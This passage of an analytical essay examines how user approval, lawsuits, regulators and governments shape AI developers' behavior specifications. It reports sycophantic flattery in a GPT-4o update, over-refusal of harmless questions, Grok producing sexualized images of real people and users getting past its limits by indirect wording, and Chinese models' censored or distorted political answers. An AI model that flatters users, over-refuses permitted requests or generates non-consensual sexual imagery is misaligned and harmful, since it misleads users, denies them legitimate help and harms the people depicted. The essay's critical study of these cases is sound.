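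This is a good argument, but it works best when people can judge what they are getting. Someone who asks for a recipe finds out at dinner whether it was any good, but someone who asks whether to cut off contact with a brother may not know for years if the advice was right, and a flattering answer makes a mistake harder to notice. The people who tried the new GPT-4o before its launch liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of the launch.

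Approval buttons also collect no feedback from people outside the conversation. If ChatGPT encourages a user to send an angry email, the recipient can't give that advice a thumbs-down. Among users, if every click counts equally, someone who chats compulsively for hours has more influence over training than someone who asks one question a week.

A developer can take this reply too far, because dismissing what people ask for in the name of their deeper interests can justify almost any restriction. OpenAI addresses both dangers in a passage of its October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. It warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need help, and that a model undermines their agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI wants the model to mention what the user may have overlooked, such as how likely they are to regret sending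 an email, and then leave the decision to the user.

That is sensible advice for a single conversation, but when OpenAI trains a model it has to decide which reactions to reward, usually before users have had time to reflect. User demand is a strong reason to amend a specification when users can judge the result themselves and bear most of the consequences. Written erotica for adults comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, if the developer can keep children out and users don't form the attachments OpenAI's advisers feared. Sycophancy does not meet them, because people who enjoy an answer often can't tell that the model is flattering them.

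### How outsiders could tell the difference

Researchers could test for sycophancy by describing the same quarrel to a model twice, each time as a different person in it. If the model tells both people they are right, its answers favor users' approval over good advice. Running the test before and after an update would show whether the update made the problem worse, even if the developer had not changed the model's specification.

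Researchers could also ask users to rate an answer immediately and again a month later, once they know how the advice turned out. If an update raises the first rating but lowers the second, it has made the model more pleasant but less useful. Researchers could survey other people affected by the advice too, such as the user's spouse or colleagues. These surveys would be slow and expensive, but they would measure the results of the advice, which thumbs-up data leaves out.

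Time spent is harder to interpret because people stay with useful tools as well as compulsive ones. The model's response when a user tries to leave is more informative. If someone writes that they have to go to bed, wishing them good night serves them better than raising an intriguing new question. It would be a bad sign if the model raised such questions more often after its developer introduced ads.

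An outsider could test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by asking it many times to recommend a hot sauce, before and after a brand starts buying ads, and tracking rival brands for comparison. Small effects would take many questions to detect. If the brand appeared in 10% of answers before the ads and 13% after, researchers would need about 1,800 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a model update or favorable new reviews.

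These tests can measure a model's behavior but can't show why its developer approved the model. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is valuable because the company identified the new training signal and admitted that favorable user trials had outweighed its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when such trials go well. Outsiders could check that promise only if OpenAI disclosed which launches it had blocked and which it had approved over its testers' objections.

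## Changes prompted by regulators, lawsuits and legislation

Legal pressure is usually better documented than commercial pressure, because plaintiffs, regulators and legislators have to put their demands in writing. But they seldom dictate the wording of a behavior specification, so the developer has to work out which changes would reduce its legal risk, and it can easily do too little or too much.

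The aims behind such demands range from popular to contested. Almost everyone wants chatbots to stop encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, and few people defend fake nude images of real women. China's requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values" is far more controversial.

### Teenagers and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

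In October the parents amended their complaint to include OpenAI's behavior specification. They alleged that the company's 2022 guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, that the May 2024 Model Spec instructed it to stay in the conversation, and that the February 2025 version moved suicide from forbidden content to topics requiring care. The parents regarded these changes as a deliberate weakening of safety. OpenAI could reply that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

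Officials soon added demands of their own, all of them public.

| Source of pressure | What it involved | How a company could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits, from August 2025 | Claims for damages and court-ordered safeguards | At trial and on appeal |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Orders for seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they limit harm to minors | By petitioning the commission; the orders accused nobody of breaking the law |
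| Letters from state attorneys general, August and December 2025 | Calls for stronger safeguards, with warnings of legal action | Only by defending a later lawsuit |
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243), signed in October 2025 | A protocol for suicidal users; for known minors, reminders every three hours to take a break and limits on sexual content | By challenging the law or defending a lawsuit under it |

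The letters had the weakest procedural limits. An attorney general can send one without proving anything, and the recipient has no ruling to appeal. The California law went through a legislature, applied to every company in its scope, and gave those companies until January 1, 2026, to comply.

OpenAI first responded in early September 2025 by promising parental controls within 120 days, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes. It then announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers as lawmakers prepared to hold a hearing on harm from chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. On November 6, while senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors, it released a blueprint for teen safety that it hoped lawmakers would use, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025).

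On December 18, 2025, OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec. They cover users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments:

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations

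The model must take extra care with topics such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, drugs and body image. Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports that it must avoid immersive romantic roleplay and must not help teenagers hide risky behavior from caregivers. These limits apply even when the user presents the request as fictional, historical or educational.

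OpenAI showed the principles to outside experts before publishing them. It named only one, the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft. OpenAI quoted the APA's general advice on protecting young people but did not say what the APA had asked it to change. The two have also announced a partnership, so the APA is not a fully independent judge of the result.

OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits or the California law. Curry (2025) made the connection in his headline, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, and he is probably right. Within four months of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, begun to roll out a system for predicting users' ages and written a separate set of principles for teenagers. These changes are better evidence of outside influence than the date of OpenAI's February 2025 revision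 on controversial topics, which nobody had formally demanded.

The California law alone does not explain the new text, because OpenAI's rules on body image and keeping secrets go beyond what the law requires. The lawsuits put legal pressure on OpenAI, but they also revealed the son's conversations with ChatGPT, which were themselves a good reason to change how it treats teenagers.

OpenAI tightened the rules again in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. An undated company table, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, says teenagers see no ads, which removes one commercial reason to prolong their conversations.

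Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, so its lawsuit could have influenced the August amendment. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, too late to have affected it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Because the officials sued instead of sending a letter, a court can now test both accounts.

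It is less clear how much the principles changed ChatGPT's behavior. Knutsson notes that the Model Spec's earlier ban on sycophancy had not stopped it. In August 2026 OpenAI began adding tests of teen safety to its system cards. The tests are useful, but OpenAI designs them itself, and ChatGPT can apply the teen rules only if it recognizes that the user is a teenager.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

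Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters revealed the rules on August 14, 2025, in an investigation that Dawn also published as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules were part of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's models. The rules let a chatbot praise a young child's body but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

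Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and before it published its article. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That explanation is hard to reconcile with who approved the document, unless the approvers had not read it closely.

The reporters had no legal power over Meta and followed no procedure beyond ordinary journalistic practice. They could damage Meta's reputation by publishing what they found, but the information they gave the company would have justified the same amendment if it had come from a junior employee.

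Official pressure came a day after publication, when Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for a congressional investigation (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). The letter was public, but Meta had nothing to appeal unless Congress followed it with a subpoena. The letter cannot have caused Meta to delete the rules, because Hawley complained in it that Meta had retracted them only after they came to light.

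Meta then announced that it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and discussions of self-harm. This training was needed in addition to the amendment because, as Stone admitted, the company had enforced its existing ban on such conversations inconsistently. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned. The company declined to release the updated document, so the public knows about the amendment only from Meta's description.

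### Sexualized images made with Grok

Meta's standards required its models to refuse requests for nude images of Taylor Swift. In late 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress real people in photographs on request. The research group AI Forensics collected posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of those images, 81% were of people who appeared to be women, and 2% were of people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

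Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. By then Malaysia had restricted access to Grok, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk’s X restricts Grok photo editing*.

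The speed and content of the change suggest that the regulators caused it. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) also reported that the restrictions followed concerns among regulators worldwide. The location-based block is especially strong evidence, because a company that had decided the images were wrong would have had little reason to allow them wherever they were legal.

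The restrictions reportedly applied when users tagged Grok in public posts but not when they used the separate Grok assistant on X. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. It produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, though the drop could be due to chance in such a small test. Grok sometimes complied even when the reporters told it that the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeated this finding in October. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests, so xAI's competitors had already found ways to prevent the problem.

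IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos, some photorealistic, that users had made with Grok's image tool. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) explains that users got around the limits by describing scenes indirectly. It also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions were effective.

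Ofcom applied pressure publicly and under detailed rules. If Ofcom believes that X has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond before making a final one. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and X can appeal to a tribunal. But X announced its main restrictions two days after the investigation began, long before Ofcom had made any finding. These protections could therefore do little to shape the change, although they would have given X a fair way to resist.

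The investigation was still open in the autumn. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, reports one definite success. X immediately changed its system after Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. Ofcom then set aside the child-safety part of the case without making findings and focused on illegal content.

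UK law also covers less of Grok's behavior than the publicity suggested. In *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom explained that it could investigate how X handled the images on its social network, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Its legal demand therefore mostly concerned sharing and removing content, and xAI had to decide what that meant for the model.

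Vergnolle argues that the European Union already had strong enough rules and needed to enforce them. X had to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not finished it by early December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

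In the United States, two Democratic attorneys general sued Musk's companies on November 23. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their claim that the companies avoided safeguards when designing Grok. The lawsuits also allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If that is right, xAI was trying to restrict something it had deliberately offered, which may help explain why the restrictions were so weak.

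### China's "core socialist values"

Chinese law directly regulates the political content of AI answers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans material that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

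The Chinese Communist Party's official list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship. An engineer could not train a model from that list alone, but TC260-003, a technical standard issued in February 2024, turns the law into requirements a company can test.

Under the standard, a developer must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and write two sets of test questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In a test of 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the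 authorities.

Developers enforce these rules both by training their models and by filtering the output. In early 2025, users saw DeepSeek's chatbot begin to answer sensitive questions and then delete its answers, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the output. But downloaded copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, which run without that filter, also avoided sensitive topics. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about these topics and released the result, so other developers can at least partly reverse the training when a model's weights are public.

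In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five models from elsewhere. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for any non-Chinese model.

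The researchers chose topics that the government was likely to censor, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. The Chinese models could also be more restrictive because their developers train them on text that the state has already censored. But they were more restrictive even when answering in English, and the gap between them and the other models narrowed on less sensitive questions. Deliberate restriction explains both results better than the training data does.

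Distortion is harder to notice than refusal because a user who gets a fluent but incomplete answer about Tiananmen Square may not realize that anything is missing, and so may not look elsewhere. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government, as a rival of China's, has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

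The Chinese government published a draft of the measures for comment in April 2023, then dropped a requirement that generated content be true and accurate. But the public does not see the keyword lists or the officials' discussions with each company. A company can in principle ask a court to review an administrative penalty, but it has little prospect of overturning a political judgment because Chinese courts are under the Party's leadership.

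It is easier to establish why Chinese developers restrict political answers than why OpenAI revised its Model Spec. The Chinese developers need official approval to launch, and that approval depends on how their models answer. Some developers may agree with the rules, but none could lawfully offer the public a chatbot that ignored them.

### Over-correction

A developer that faces penalties for harmful answers but not for needless refusals has a reason to make its model refuse too much. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests for such refusals with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. No regulator had demanded these refusals, so companies can over-correct even without legal pressure.

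The best evidence that legal and public pressure made ChatGPT too cautious comes from Sam Altman. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and conceded that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. Altman was announcing looser rules for adults, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of the old ones, but he was also admitting a flaw in his own product.

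Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that families had sued over harm to their children, adopted a broader restriction in November 2025, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations. The ban prevents helpful conversations as well as harmful ones. On the day he signed the companion-chatbot law, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it could unintentionally ban minors from using such chatbots altogether.

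OpenAI's teen rules carry a smaller version of the same risk. A student who wants to rehearse a love scene from *Romeo and Juliet* may run into the limit on romantic roleplay, which applies even in fiction. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* warns that a flat, judgmental refusal can leave a teenager feeling shut down, whereas a supportive reply can redirect the conversation. OpenAI also applies the teen rules whenever it is unsure of a user's age, so some adults will be subject to them until they verify their age.

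When OpenAI released safety policies for other developers' teen products in March 2026, it listed overly broad filtering among the failures it hoped to prevent. The policies cover five categories of harm, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*. A developer that adopts them should check whether its model will still explain eating disorders to a student writing a biology essay.

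Published tests suggest that xAI under-corrected Grok, which continued to produce images that the company had promised to block. Of these legal demands, only the Chinese standard sets a numerical limit on needless refusals. That limit does not guarantee useful answers, because a model can meet it by giving the official account of a sensitive subject instead of declining to discuss it. A good test of over-correction therefore has to count refusals and check whether answers are accurate and complete.

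## When pressure makes an amendment illegitimate

Pressure alone doesn't make an amendment illegitimate. Lawsuits probably helped bring about OpenAI's rules for teenagers, but few people would want the company to withdraw the rules for that reason. Many more would object if a president threatened a developer until it amended its specification to stop its model from criticizing him.

An amendment's legitimacy is also different from its quality. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightfully. That belief can be wrong, especially if people never hear about a threat, so a better test is whether they would still have good reason to accept the decision if they knew how the developer reached it. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on power and AI, distinguishes three standards: power should serve justified ends,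 follow appropriate procedures, and belong to people with the authority to use it. An amendment can serve a good end and still fail on procedure or authority. Taint is the legitimacy an amendment loses because of how it came about.

### The argument for taint

The simplest argument that pressure taints an amendment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An amendment is legitimate only if the people entitled to make it do so for reasons that bear on how the model should behave.
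2. A developer that amends its specification to escape a penalty or win a reward is not acting for such reasons.
3. Therefore, such an amendment is not legitimate.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Judges are also expected to decide for relevant reasons. If a judge takes a bribe to acquit a defendant who happens to be innocent, the verdict is correct, but nobody can rely on it, because the judge would have acquitted a guilty defendant for the same money. A company has more freedom than a court, but its specification affects millions of people who had no part in writing it, and they have to trust that the drafters were trying to work out how the model should treat them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a similar principle in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018), that legislators should decide on the merits.

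The premise about penalties and rewards relies on the difference between reasons and pressure. For example, an agency's offer to pay for a rule doesn't make the rule better.

### Whether a rule's origin affects its merit

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. A critic could say that the argument that pressure taints an amendment commits this fallacy, since a good rule is good no matter who demanded it.

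The critic is right about the rule's content. Musk's dislike of the news media doesn't show that Grok should trust it. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig makes a related point in *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), where he defines corruption broadly enough to include the *Washington Post*'s effect on Richard Nixon's presidency. The newspaper's reporting weakened the administration and the public's trust in it, but Lessig thinks the larger ends of democracy fully justified this.

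But the argument that pressure taints an amendment is about legitimacy, so a rule can be good even if its adoption was illegitimate. In that case, the developer should reconsider the rule properly and may well decide to keep it.

A rule's origin can also be evidence about its merit when outsiders can't fully examine what the rule does. An instruction to be balanced on controversial topics, for example, leaves most of the decisions to whoever trains the model. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that when the constitution tells Claude to be ethical, the word in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean while generating training data. He was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. The public sees neither that data nor all of the training techniques. If a threat produced a vague sentence, it may also influence how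 staff apply that sentence, and nobody could tell from the wording. The objection that judging a rule by its origin commits the genetic fallacy is therefore more convincing for precise rules than for vague ones.

### Mixed motives

Companies rarely act for a single reason, so a second objection is that hardly any amendment is made purely to escape a penalty. The philosopher Robert Nozick addressed mixed motives in a 1969 essay that still shapes most work on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of Nozick's conditions. Applied to a behavior specification, an official coerces a developer if and only if:

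- the official wants to stop the developer from keeping its current text
- the official communicates a claim to the developer
- according to the claim, the official will respond to a refusal in a way that makes keeping the text less attractive than changing it
- the developer finds the claim credible
- the developer changes the text
- part of the developer's reason is to make the official's response less likely

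Because fear of the penalty only has to be part of the reason, mixed motives don't rule out coercion. But this makes it easy for an amendment to count as tainted. If a developer has approved an amendment and a threatening letter the day before publication makes it even slightly keener to go ahead, the letter meets Nozick's conditions, although the developer would have published anyway. At the other extreme, Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* mentions a robbery victim who complies without being coerced, because they think the gun is fake and hand over the money out of pity.

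A more useful test is whether the developer would have adopted this text, at about this time, without the pressure. Courts ask something similar in retaliation cases. Pressure may also account for only part of the text. If staff had already drafted a rule against volunteering political opinions, and a threat led the company to forbid all discussion of the president's policies, the threat taints only the added restriction.

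Outsiders often can't answer that question, as OpenAI's February 2025 revision showed. Nozick's account doesn't help with anticipatory compliance either, because nobody has communicated a threat. Thompson's account of institutional corruption is more helpful because it doesn't require a bad motive. His original example was the Keating Five, US senators who improperly intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a businessman who had contributed to their campaigns. Senators are supposed to raise money and help constituents, and at least some of the five did not seem to have the usual motives of corrupt politicians.

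Thompson looks for a gain that is useful to the institution, an advantage for the outsider (usually access, not a specific favor), and conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. Suppose an AI company is bidding for a large federal contract and lets the team preparing the bid rewrite its rules on political topics. Everyone involved may sincerely believe in the new rules, but the arrangement still tends to put winning the contract ahead of the merits of the rules. An investigator could establish this from records of who did what, without having to prove anyone's motives.

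Lessig compares institutional corruption to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north. In his account, influence is corrupting when it is systematic and someone uses it to divert the institution from its purpose or make that purpose harder to achieve. He is particularly concerned with improper dependence, as when members of Congress, who should depend on the people alone, come to depend on a small number of campaign donors.

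This is harder to apply to an AI company, which properly depends on customers, investors and the law. Thompson's example of auditors suggests a workable standard. An auditing firm needs paying clients, but it shouldn't rely exclusively on fees from a company it audits. Similarly, a developer can sell to a government, but if it couldn't survive losing that government's business, readers should be more suspicious of its rules about how the model discusses that government.

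But this kind of evidence can show that a company's process is unreliable without showing that pressure altered any particular sentence.

### Threats, offers and ordinary pressure

Developers always revise their specifications under some pressure from competitors, customers or critics. If pressure alone made an amendment illegitimate, every amendment would be illegitimate, and the term would be useless.

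Philosophers often separate coercion from ordinary bargaining by distinguishing threats from offers. Someone who makes a threat proposes to leave the other person worse off than some baseline if they refuse, while someone who makes an offer does not. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beaten or enslaved.

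A government contract raises the same problem. If an agency refuses to renew a contract unless the developer changes its specification, the developer is worse off than it expected, but it had no right to a renewal. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer.

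A moral baseline handles such cases better. Under the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, an agency clearly does not coerce a developer by declining to buy its model. It probably does if it threatens to stop other customers from dealing with the developer, because the developer is entitled to trade with them and may be unable to survive without them.

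A threat to do something lawful can still be improper if its condition is wrong. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrolls in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using the threat of a report to recruit a patient is not. Similarly, a regulator may investigate a chatbot's privacy practices, but may not offer to drop the investigation if the chatbot stops criticizing a minister.

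An offer can also depend on earlier coercion. The philosopher David Zimmerman described an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. A government that blocked a developer's other sales and then offered it a contract would be doing something similar.

However, an amendment can be illegitimate even if nobody coerced the developer, as when a company takes a bribe to praise a product. Wertheimer's requirement that the victim of coercion have no reasonable choice helps decide whether to excuse the victim. An amendment can be illegitimate without meeting that requirement, because even a weak threat that a braver company would have ignored can change what users read.

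Kiener explains that coercion normally makes people less blameworthy and their consent invalid. So a developer that gives in to a threat of ruin may deserve sympathy, but the threat makes its amendment less legitimate.

### The claims of elected governments

A third objection is that an elected government, unlike other powerful outsiders, has a right to be heeded. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that documents like Claude's constitution are about values as well as technology, and that voters choose politicians partly for their values. They say these documents are the part of AI alignment where policymakers are most qualified to act. Carlsmith also thinks actual lawmaking expresses the democratic will better than a focus group or a panel of experts does.

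This objection points to a mistake in the argument that pressure taints an amendment. If a legislature passes a valid law on how chatbots should treat children, the law itself is a reason bearing on how a model should behave, and the fine for disobeying it only reinforces that reason. A developer that amends its specification to comply is therefore not acting illegitimately, even if it preferred the old text.

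Government officials are owed obedience only when they act through the lawful procedures of their office. John Locke, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, argued that an official who exceeds the power granted by law "ceases in that to be a magistrate". A developer has a much stronger obligation to follow a law that a legislature has debated in public than to follow instructions given in a phone call by one of the legislators who voted for it.

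A formal legal process doesn't by itself make an amendment legitimate either. China's rules on core socialist values went through a formal process, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the party that wrote them. Even a freely elected legislature would undermine its own authority if it prohibited models from criticizing it, because voters need that criticism to decide whether to reelect its members. American voters also can't authorize rules for users in other countries, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

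McMullan and Frazier also worry that a government able to rewrite Claude's constitution could later rewrite its successor "in the opposite direction." Except on a narrow range of catastrophic risks, they want the people who build with and rely on a model to shape its values. Reversibility alone is not a decisive objection to government action, since new governments often reverse tax and education policies. The objection is more serious for political content, because a model's account of history should not change whenever another party wins an election.

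### The company's own authority

The argument for taint also depends on the assumption that somebody was entitled to make the amendment. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, doubts that AI companies are. He argues that AI has a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern it. Anthropic has been open about its intentions for Claude, but publishing a document does not make the company accountable to the people the document affects. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* similarly finds that the document says little about how Anthropic will let others hold it to account.

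*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) sets an even stricter standard, requiring all rightful authority to come from the people subject to it. By that standard, no developer has ever made a legitimate amendment, whether or not it was under pressure.

This standard is too strict to be useful for comparing amendments. A developer has some claim to write its own specification because it builds the model, answers for it in court, and can lose customers who dislike it. The claim is weak, especially since, by Carlsmith's count, only three or four companies lead the industry, and dissatisfied users have few alternatives. But the weakness of the company's claim does not give whoever pressures it most the right to decide what the specification says.

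Given the doubts about the company, outside pressure can sometimes make a specification more legitimate. Thompson suggests that, as a minimum standard, institutions that don't claim to be democratic should give their members the opportunity to be consulted and to have their interests fairly considered. If a few executives wrote a rule for the company's convenience, and a legislature replaced it after public hearings, the new rule would come closer to that standard.

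Other proposals would give the original text a better foundation. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, argues that each leading developer should offer many AIs with different values. A single improper amendment would then also affect fewer people.

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Outside pressure taints an amendment if the source had no right to use that pressure for that purpose, or if nobody with proper authority judged the change on its merits. It does so only to the extent that it changed the amendment's text.

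### One sentence adopted in three ways

Suppose a developer adds this sentence to its specification: "On contested political questions, present the strongest case for each major position, and do not favor one unless the user asks." The rule is realistic because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) already has Claude give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though businesses can turn this off for purposes such as debate practice.

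The first version of the story, in which the developer adopts the sentence after a user study, resembles a real case. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. According to Abiri, the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness.

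A study like this gives the developer reasons to adopt the sentence but leaves it free to refuse. The developer still chooses the participants and the questions, and a majority of participants can be unfair to a minority. These are ordinary flaws in the evidence, and they don't make the amendment illegitimate.

A government agency might make the sentence a condition of a contract. There is little to object to if the developer applies it only to the agency's version, since the agency is entitled to decide how its own tools behave. But if the developer adds it to the general specification just to win the contract, the agency has in effect decided how the model talks to a student in Brazil, over whom it has no authority. Most of that objection would go away if a review honestly asked whether the sentence was good for other users. If the agency had threatened to drive away the developer's private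 customers, however, the sentence would be objectionable even if the review approved it, unless the developer would have adopted it anyway.

Finally, suppose the company's owner sees an answer he dislikes at 11 p.m. and tells an engineer to add the sentence by morning. The sentence is fair to both sides, and the owner may sincerely believe in it. But nobody has checked whether the model will now give equal space to people who deny that the climate is warming. The engineer would have added a one-sided sentence just as quickly, so this one is fair only by luck. As with the bribed judge, the result may be right, but the process gives nobody a reason to trust it.

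The three models may also diverge over time, even though their specifications use the same words, because someone has to decide which questions are "contested" and which positions are "major". If the change came from the study, trainers can consult the participants' answers. If it came from the contract, they will probably look at what the agency tests, and if it came from the owner's order, at what he is likely to complain about.

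### Questions to ask about an amendment

The table applies seven questions to these stories, assuming that the developer adds the sentence to its general specification.

| Question | User study | Contract condition | Owner's overnight order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What standing does the source have? | Users are affected but have no authority to decide | Authority over its own purchases only | Legal control of the company |
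| What means did it use? | Opinions and information | Refusal to buy | A direct order |
| Does the content have independent support? | Yes, from the study | Only if the developer reviews it separately | None yet |
| Did the developer follow its normal process? | Yes | Yes, if reviewers were free to say no | No |
| Did it disclose the source and the reasons? | It can publish the study | The contract may be confidential | Probably not |
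| How easily can it reverse the change? | Through an ordinary revision | At the cost of the contract | In minutes, if the owner agrees |
| Does the change shield the source from criticism? | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The last row is marked "possibly" because a neutral sentence can protect the powerful. If the agency or the owner has done something wrong and denies it, trainers could treat the matter as contested and train the model to give the denial as much space as the evidence.

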